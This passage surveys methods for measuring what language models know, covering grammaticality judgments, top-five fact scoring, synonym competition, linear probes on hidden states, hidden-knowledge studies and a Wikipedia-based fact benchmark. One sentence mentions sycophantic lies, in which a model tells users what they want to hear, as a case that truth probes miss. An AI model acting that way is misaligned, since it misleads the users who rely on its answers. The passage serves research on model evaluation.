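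Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They replied that the models gave no error messages, and that the claim that models have human-like language becomes unfalsifiable if critics may dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models. The first reply is weak, since a language model will produce an answer whether or not it can do the task. The second raises a serious worry, but it does not apply to tests that use sentence pairs, which a model can fail. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) places the burden of proof on those who hold models to human standards, and counts it as a bias to do so without a reason to think those standards apply.

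Another test in the letter avoids the argument about fairness. Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the human participants, which were to answer "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. Only davinci2 still leaned towards "yes". The two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the people, even by the original answer key. Dentella and colleagues had put their sentences online, so the newer models may have been trained on them. If they were not, asking a good enough model gave a fair result by 2024.

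### Why small models lose more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the pattern with an idea from child psychology: task demands, the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. In an arithmetic test, turning the sum into a story about apples adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

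If demands weigh more on weaker models, the gap between an easy and a demanding version of a test should shrink as models grow. Hu and Frank checked this on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. For grammar they measured the gap in log odds, where *a* is the accuracy from reading probabilities and *b* the accuracy from asking:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

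The gap shrank as models got larger, both for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage. In number puzzles, the gap between choosing an answer and writing one out also shrank. On trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, the trend was too weak to be reliable. The grammar result is fairly fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and in two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, size made little difference because the models did hardly better than chance when asked.

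A second experiment followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training. Its word predictions were good early, but its answers to a question about the next word took much longer to catch up. This is useful evidence because the model's size and design stayed fixed. A researcher who relied only on the question would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

### What larger models changed

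By 2025 the advantage of reading probabilities had reversed for the largest open models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods on 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 sentence pairs and eight ways of asking. Reading probabilities gave better results for models below 70 billion parameters, while asking gave better results for those with 70 billion or more.

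Both methods were accurate, but they often failed on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa, which measures how much the two methods agree beyond chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. Both would fail on about 3% of pairs, and each would fail on another 7% that the other gets right. Using either method alone would then understate how many contrasts the model can distinguish by at least one of them.

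Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers give privileged access to its own probabilities. Any two good models will agree about most sentences, so a correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities would not be enough to show this. The researchers therefore checked whether model A's answers matched A's probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model B, such as one that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The match with A's own probabilities was no better. The result was the same when the models were asked which of two words better continued a text, in both ordinary prose and nonsense. The answers contain information about grammar, but the models seem to arrive at it without using the probabilities with which they write. Larger or closed models could still give different results.

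*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested recent instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Asking the model a question worked only in sufficiently large models, but in those it could be more robust than reading probabilities for sentences unlike those the model typically writes. This makes sense because an odd style lowers a sentence's probability, just as an error does.

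Researchers have to ask questions of many leading models because they can't read the probabilities they need. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed the option of reading arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives such restrictions as a reason for asking, and shows the model both sentences at once because it answered "yes" too often when shown single sentences.

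### Counting the first five answers

LAMA and similar fact tests already use the model's probabilities, but precision at one counts only the top-ranked word. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted a success if the right answer was among a model's *n* most probable tokens. Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first on 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and in the top five on 57.9%. They conclude that models store far more facts than their answers show. In their main example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia.

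The correct answer can appear in a model's top five even if the model hasn't learned the fact being tested. A model that has learned only which cities are in Washington might list Seattle, Spokane, Tacoma, Olympia and Vancouver in any order. It would get full credit for the capital without having learned which city that is.

A model that ranks *m* plausible answers at random puts the right one in its first five with probability 5/*m*. For a question about continents that is 5/7, or 71%, and for a footballer's position it is close to certain. The table adjusts Llama-3-8B's two scores with the correction for guessing used for the drug questions in *CLADE*. This correction assumes that the model either knows an answer or ranks the plausible ones at random.

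| Plausible answers per question | Known, from first place (%) | Known, from top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 50 | 15.5 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 55.7 |

With eight plausible answers or fewer, 57.9% would be below chance. Many DBpedia questions have far more plausible answers, so guessing of this kind cannot explain the whole rise. But the correction is too mild where some answers are much more common than others, as "Antarctica" was in LAMA. A simple control would score each top-five list against the right answer to a different question of the same type. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the control score would count as knowledge of the particular subject.

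The scoring rule is a bigger problem. Because models split words into pieces, Tao and colleagues accepted any token that shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. By that rule, "the" matches "Netherlands" and "and" matches "Finland". Their results suggest that such accidental matches were common. When they counted the first 100 tokens, Llama-3-8B scored 90.5% on the most popular subjects and 87.1% on the most obscure, although the accuracy of its actual answers nearly halved, from 9.8% to 5.1%. On questions about popular books, it scored 67.8%, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored 44.2%. Tao and colleagues infer that larger models don't necessarily know more, but accidental matches seem a more likely explanation.

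The headline figure of 57.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results, where the same model's top-five scores are all lower, at 48.3% for popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for obscure ones.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues gives a more believable estimate. The prompt told models to say "unsure" if they did not know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. The researchers removed uninformative tokens from the list of possible next tokens, added the most probable remaining one to the prompt and let the model finish its answer. For popular subjects, Llama-3-8B rose from 9.8% to 13.6% correct and Llama-3-70B from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B hardly changed (16.5% to 16.7%). The option to say "unsure" had therefore hidden some right answers, including about half of Llama-3-70B's.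 Some will have been lucky guesses, since the models could no longer decline to answer. Even counting those, Llama-3-8B gained about four points, a tenth of what the top-five score suggests.

### When synonyms share the probability

Checking only whether the right answer is the model's most probable word can also understate knowledge when the answer has several names. Suppose a model completes "She lay down on the ___" with "bed" at 30%, "couch" at 25% and "sofa" at 20%. "Bed" ranks first, although "couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing and total 45%. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) calls this surface form competition and notes that it can occur even between spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". A test could likewise miss a model's knowledge of a fact about Britain if the model divides its probability among "Britain", "UK"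 and "England" and the answer key lists only one.

Competition between variants can also lower a top-five score, whereas lucky guesses raise it. If three spellings of one wrong answer fill three of the five places, only two are left for other answers. Minimal pairs largely avoid this problem because both sentences use almost the same words. Researchers lose this protection when they compare whole statements with different answers, as Kissling and colleagues did for facts, because one country's name may be more common or have more variants than another's.

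The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the words in a group *G* that mean the same:

$$P(G \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w \in G} P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, did this for GPT-2 by sorting its vocabulary into groups of similar tokens. Their main results used 80 groups for about 50,000 tokens, or some 600 per group. Groups that large suited their study of how people read but would be far too coarse for testing facts. If one group held all the cities in Washington, a model would get full marks for answering "Seattle" when the correct answer was another of those cities. A researcher testing knowledge has to decide which names are equivalent for each answer.

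### People's answers miss words too

The human cloze test can also miss words that people know. A study usually collects one word per person from 40 to 100 people and takes the share who wrote a word as its probability. One of the collections that Nair and Oh used has 216 target words, each in sentences that make it more or less predictable. People supplied the target about 91% of the time in the most predictable versions, such as "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear ___ in class" for "glasses". They supplied it only about 1% of the time in the least predictable versions, such as the same sentence with the opening "Her mother was adamant that". A word with a true probability of 1% has a 67% chance of never appearing among 40 answers and a 40% chance among 90. A count of zero is therefore almost no evidence that people would find the word unacceptable, and even less that they don't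 know it.

People and models can also rank reasonable answers differently. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared small, older models with people on 3,085 sentences. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", people most often wrote "hive", while GPT-2 ranked "bee" first, "swarm" second and "hive" third. Across all the sentences, Pythia-160M ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

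Nair and Oh measured how much this kind of counting loses. On four of six measures, GPT-2's probabilities were better than human cloze answers at predicting how long people spend reading each word. To put the same model under the restriction of the human studies, the researchers then drew as many words from it as there were human answers and used the counts in place of the probabilities. GPT-2's overall advantage disappeared.

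## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A model computes answer probabilities in its last step, so it might represent a fact earlier and still give the right word a low probability. Researchers look for such cases by training classifiers on the model's hidden states. If a classifier separates right answers from wrong ones better than the output probabilities do, researchers call the difference hidden knowledge.

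### Training and scoring a classifier

A network computes a hidden state for every token at each of its layers. In Llama-3-8B, each of these hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers. To train a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect pairs of questions and answers, and label each pair right or wrong.
2. Run every pair through the language model and record the hidden state *h* at one layer, usually at the last token.
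3. Find the weights *v* and the constant *c* that make the output of the formula below high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. Test the result on pairs that played no part in the training.

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(v \cdot h + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The language model's weights stay fixed while the classifier is trained. The classifier is linear, so it can only multiply each number in *h* by a weight and add up the results. Some researchers instead use small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

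Accuracy depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "right". Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right item *x*⁺ gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen wrong item *x*⁻:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier that scores every right item 0.03 and every wrong item 0.02 has an AUC of 1, even though it would reject every item at a threshold of 0.5.

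### Whether the classifier has learned the task itself

A hidden state contains much information about the words the model has just processed, so a classifier may learn to work out the label from those words alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves its input completely. The same problem arose with optimised prompts, which recovered about 20% of LAMA's facts from a BERT with random weights.

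To measure the problem, Hewitt and Liang trained classifiers to label words by part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the classifiers again. "Dog" might now count as an adverb wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so a classifier can get them right only by memorising them. They call this a control task, and they define a classifier's selectivity as the difference between its two scores:

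$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

| Classifier | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three classifiers do equally well on real parts of speech. But the large network memorised the random labels almost as well as it learned the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear classifier memorised many of the random labels.

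A high score on a control task shows that a classifier can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. The classifiers in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the study trained control classifiers on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real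 classifiers' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even when a hidden state contains the information, the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes experiments in which researchers removed the information a classifier relied on, such as parts of speech, from the hidden state. The model's word predictions did not always get much worse, even when the classifier had been very accurate. In another experiment, researchers used a classifier for subject–verb agreement to adjust hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement. So models use some of the information that classifiers find, but a classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show which information they use.

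Critics of word-prediction probes can accept Belinkov's point, since they argue that models contain information they fail to use. But the point does limit what a classifier can show, because a classifier may recover a fact that no prompt would bring out.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined hidden knowledge formally and then measured it. On their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Let *A* be the right answers to a question *q*, *B* the plausible wrong ones and *S* a method of scoring answers with the model's help. Then

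$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. *K* is therefore the share of right–wrong pairs that the method puts in the right order. The full definition also averages over all wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording because of the cost.

*K* is closely related to the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question. Telling easy questions from hard ones can raise a method's AUC over a whole dataset, because answers to easy questions are more often right, but it doesn't raise *K*.

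A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. The researchers tested three external scores:

- the answer probability, which multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens
- the same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage
- P(True), for which the prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and the model has to choose "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect; the score is the probability of "A"

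The internal score was the output of a linear classifier. If this score has a higher average *K* than every external score by more than chance would explain, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma-2-9B gave six candidate answers these scores:

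| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | yes | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW Group | no | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | .245 | .028 |
| BMW | no | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | .002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. Ranked by answer probability, "Volvo" is above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so *K* is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers *K* to 2/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, and its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The classifier ranks all eight correctly.

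By this definition, Gemma has perfect internal knowledge of who made this bus, because *K* measures only whether the classifier ranks the answers in the right order. But the classifier's highest score is .465, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected both right answers.

A classifier could also take a shortcut in this example, because both right answers share a word with the question. In the LAMA data, a simple classifier had learned from names alone that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contain the whole answer, but this question remained because it contains only part of "Volvo Buses".

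### What the classifier found in three models

The main experiment tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these kinds of questions because the answers are specific and hard to guess.

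For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. If the dataset's own answer was still missing, as it was for 64% of questions, they added that too. They used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to label each answer right or wrong. Its labels matched people's more than 99% of the time, partly because most answers were obviously wrong. About 9% of the answers it labeled right for questions about manufacturers were wrong.

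The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answers correctly. For each question, the right example was the model's own answer, and the wrong example was an answer that it gave under more random sampling. They left out questions that the model gets wrong, because a classifier trained on those might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

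The classifier had a higher average *K* than any external score for every model and every relation. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models could recognise right answers better than they could produce them, even when measured without hidden states.

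*K* cannot exceed 1, so a lead of 57% is possible only if the best external score is 0.64 or lower. A random order would score 0.5. Gemma's large gap is therefore due as much to poor external scores as to a good classifier.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no right answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of sets of 1,000 samples, so the model was very unlikely to produce these answers.

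Chance cannot explain this result, because the spouse questions average more than 200 different candidates each, and a random order would put the true answer first less than 1% of the time. However, "never generated" describes only immediate answers to one wording of the question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking before answering lets models give correct answers that they would otherwise almost never produce.

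Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to pick the model's final answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Sampled answer with the highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Sampled answer with the highest classifier score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
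| The same, with the true answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| A right answer whenever the model sampled one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

The third row is the only one that uses the classifier without help from the answer key, and it is just one to three points above the first. The classifier also missed many of the right answers available to it. Gemma sampled a right answer to nearly half of the questions, but the classifier picked one for less than a quarter of them. Gemma had the largest gap in *K* but gained least here, so a large gap in ranking need not mean that many facts are easy to retrieve.

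### A model that always answers yes

Two studies tested how much a classifier's success depends on access to the model's hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared classifiers with the model's own output scores. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared them with classifiers trained on a different model's hidden states. Neither study repeated the experiment on ranking answers, and their tasks differ considerably from it.

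| Study | Parameters (billions) | Material | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 7–9 | Factual questions | Which candidate answer is right |
| Villuri and colleagues | 0.6–8 | Logic problems, mazes | Whether a stated conclusion is true |
| Ashuach and colleagues | 7–9, with a check at 32 | Factual questions, mathematics | Whether the model will answer correctly |

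Villuri and colleagues asked models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Each of 600 problems appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as a "not" or a swap of two nouns. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

From these answers alone, the model seems to know nothing about which conclusions follow. But a linear classifier trained on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96, even on types of argument that were not in its training set. This looks like a dramatic case of hidden knowledge until one checks the model's output scores. The margin between them is

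$$m = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO})$$

and the model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Ranking the conclusions by *m*, with no classifier and no training, gives an AUC of 0.89. The model did tend to give valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones. However, all the margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the answer was always YES.

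The remedy is to answer YES only if *m* exceeds a higher threshold. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, also gave 81%. The classifier's accuracy was 89.8%, so changing the threshold closed 31 of the about 40 percentage points between the model's original accuracy and the classifier's.

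Giving the model four worked examples had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The AUC of the margins hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by stopping the model from always answering YES, and only slightly by improving how it ranked the conclusions.

A similar bias may have affected the dispute about grammar, in which davinci3 accepted most ungrammatical sentences even though its probabilities separated nearly all sentence pairs. The bias also varies with the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording and answer words such as YES and NO. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking varied much less.

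Changing the threshold doesn't always help. When the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so their order was almost perfectly reversed. The model had apparently mixed up which letter meant what.

In larger models the classifier's advantage nearly disappears:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
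| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the model's own margin | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| AUC of the classifier | .964 | .989 | .989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has excellent margins, but its written answers are worse than the smaller model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

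The classifier's score also overstates how well the small model can check an argument. When the researchers removed the premises, a classifier trained on the hidden states for the conclusion alone still reached 0.82, since invalid conclusions often sound implausible on their own, especially when they contain "not". When the invalid version used the same words with the roles swapped, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so some of the signal does depend on the premises.

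A second task removed this shortcut. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. The incorrect positions were correct answers to other mazes, so a classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.50. With two or three moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUC of 0.59, and the classifier trained on hidden states had 0.70. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.54 and 0.58). The short mazes are a modest example of hidden states containing information that the output scores mostly lack.

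Studies that compare a classifier only with the model's answers may therefore be measuring threshold errors too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples and had it label 920 queries by the capabilities they require. In 29.6% of cases the classifier got all three labels right and the model's answer did not, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. The classifier had a further advantage because it had learned the labelling scheme from a training set, while the model had only the four examples. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) likewise found that classifiers on the same model's middle layers were more accurate than the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

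### Whether this explains the gap on factual questions

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That is well supported for their logic problems, but a threshold error cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* doesn't use a threshold. They computed P(True) from the scores of "A" and "B" alone, which makes it a function of the margin between the two:

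$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\,\text{score}(A)}}{e^{\,\text{score}(A)} + e^{\,\text{score}(B)}} = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to every margin raises or lowers all the values of P(True) without changing their order, and *K* depends only on the order. A model that labeled every proposed answer correct could still have a *K* of 1. The external scores in the factual study therefore already included the kind of margin that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the classifier still outperformed them.

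A constant could matter indirectly by creating ties. If a strong tendency to answer "correct" pushes many values close to 1, a computer that stores them with few digits may record two different values as equal. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" at .980 may be such a case. Giving half credit for ties would show how much this contributes. A tendency to favour certain kinds of answer, such as famous names, could also lower *K*, because it would shift some margins more than others.

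Villuri and colleagues also found a more serious challenge. They had models write their own conclusions and trained classifiers to predict whether these were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted this slightly better than the hidden states did (AUC 0.87 versus 0.86). When two strong models, rather than a keyword rule, judged correctness, the features' lead for the 4-billion-parameter model grew to 12 or 13 points. This was because the tested models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without access to the network.

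Villuri and colleagues did not test short factual answers, which offer fewer such clues. But the right and wrong training examples in the factual study did differ in form. Every right example matched the dataset's answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling, which tends to produce odd wording. A classifier could learn that names in the dataset's style are more likely to be right. This would help most when the model never sampled the true answer, because the researchers then copied that answer from the dataset and the model generated all the others.

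The classifier might also have learned which answers are common. The filters that Gekhman and colleagues describe keep test questions out of the training set, but they allow the same answer to appear in both sets. For example, a big record label can be the right answer for many musicians. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the gap also appears for questions about spouses, where answers hardly ever recur.

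A simple control would test for both shortcuts. Researchers could add to each question's candidates the right answer to a different question about the same relation, such as another author's name, and count how often the classifier ranks it first. This added answer comes from the same dataset as the right one, and the model is just as unlikely to have sampled it. If the classifier ranked it first in 3% of questions, the 9% would shrink to about 6%.

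### Reading another model's hidden states

Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only the model's hidden state at the end of the question. As a control, they tried to make the same prediction from the hidden states of a different model that had processed the same question. If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's success as well as Gemma's own do, the classifier is probably detecting a property of the question, such as its difficulty.

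The experiments tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states generally predicted a model's success about as well as the model's own. Gemma's hidden states were slightly better than the other models' at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that they are more informative in general.

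However, Llama and Gemma were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Anything in Llama's hidden states that predicts Llama's success therefore also predicts Gemma's well, so a signal specific to Gemma would be hard to detect. For this reason, the researchers looked separately at the questions that only one model got right.

On those questions, the models' own hidden states did better for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, by which Ashuach and colleagues mean the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC:

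$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}}}$$

In a version of the test that added Qwen-3-32B to the comparison, the advantage in AUC was only 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine results remained statistically significant. The largest advantage, 0.034, was Gemma's on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It was 6.8% of the distance between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for that model and 0.53 for Gemma. On the full set of questions, the two AUCs are about 0.73 and 0.75. Nearly all of the predictive accuracy therefore came from questions on which the models agree.

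Testing only on questions where the two models differ also puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage. If a classifier has partly learned to predict Gemma's success from signs that Llama will succeed, those signs favor the wrong prediction on every one of these questions. This makes it hard to interpret how large an advantage a model's own hidden states have. But such signs would have to be specific to Llama, so the result still suggests that a model's hidden states contain information about its own recall that another model's do not.

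On mathematics problems, a model's own hidden states gave no significant advantage, even where the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can process, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers.

These results bear only indirectly on hidden knowledge, because a hidden state may show that the model is about to get a question wrong without containing any information about the right answer. The same control would still be useful for ranked answers. Researchers could train a classifier on Llama's hidden states and use it to rank Gemma's candidate answers. If it ranked them poorly, that would suggest the classifier needs something specific to Gemma, but good rankings would be harder to interpret because Llama may also know the fact. A clean test needs a second model that certainly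 was never trained on the fact, which is easiest to arrange if researchers plant the fact in the first model's training data.

### Truth or familiarity

Even when a classifier's signal comes from the model's own memory, much of it may reflect how familiar the model is with the things a question mentions, rather than truth. In a further test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns. On the factual datasets, classifiers trained on the hidden states for these words kept 54% to 75% of their lead over chance.

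Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated familiarity from truth by dividing a model's errors into two kinds. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is a guess. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is also wrong, but it is drawing on a real association between Obama and the city. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as one of association if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

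By this test, 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors came from associations. Error-detection methods, including classifiers on hidden states, separated ordinary guesses from correct answers well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For the association errors, the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the answer is true.

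A classifier may also find a signal that works only for the kind of question it was trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that classifiers trained to recognise correct answers on one task usually failed on others, because their weights pointed in very different directions. By contrast, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that classifiers trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked on the other four, but did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A classifier trained on all the types together did well on every one, so a general signal exists, though a classifier trained on only one type may miss it.

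Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the same four relations, so their results don't show whether it found a general signal of truth. But its task was harder than separating true statements from arbitrary false ones, because the wrong candidates were the model's own answers. Many of these, like "BMW" for the Volvo B58, were probably errors of association, and familiarity alone would not be enough to rank the truth above them. Familiarity could be enough when the subject is obscure and the model's other answers are guesses. A classifier might then put a person's true spouse first only because the two names occurred together in training. That association is information from the model's weights, but it is less than knowing that the two are married.

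## The same fact tested in several contexts, with and without thinking

Outside researchers cannot train classifiers on the hidden states of most commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only the models' written answers and tested each fact in several contexts. A model that produces a fact in one context but not in another must have encoded it, unless the correct answer was a guess. They conclude that the strongest models encode nearly all the facts in the test and that most of the remaining errors are failures of recall.

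### Ten questions about one fact

The researchers built a benchmark, WikiProfile, by having Gemini-2.5-Pro pick facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. They removed any fact for which a web search turned up more than one possible answer, which left 2,150 facts. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

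| Task | What the model gets | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Contextual question | Nearly the same text, then a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Direct question, two wordings | Only a question asking for the bassist | Bobby Paterson | Knowledge |
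| Reverse question, two wordings | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money | Knowledge |
| Multiple choice, four versions | Each of the four bare questions with four options | As above | Recognition |

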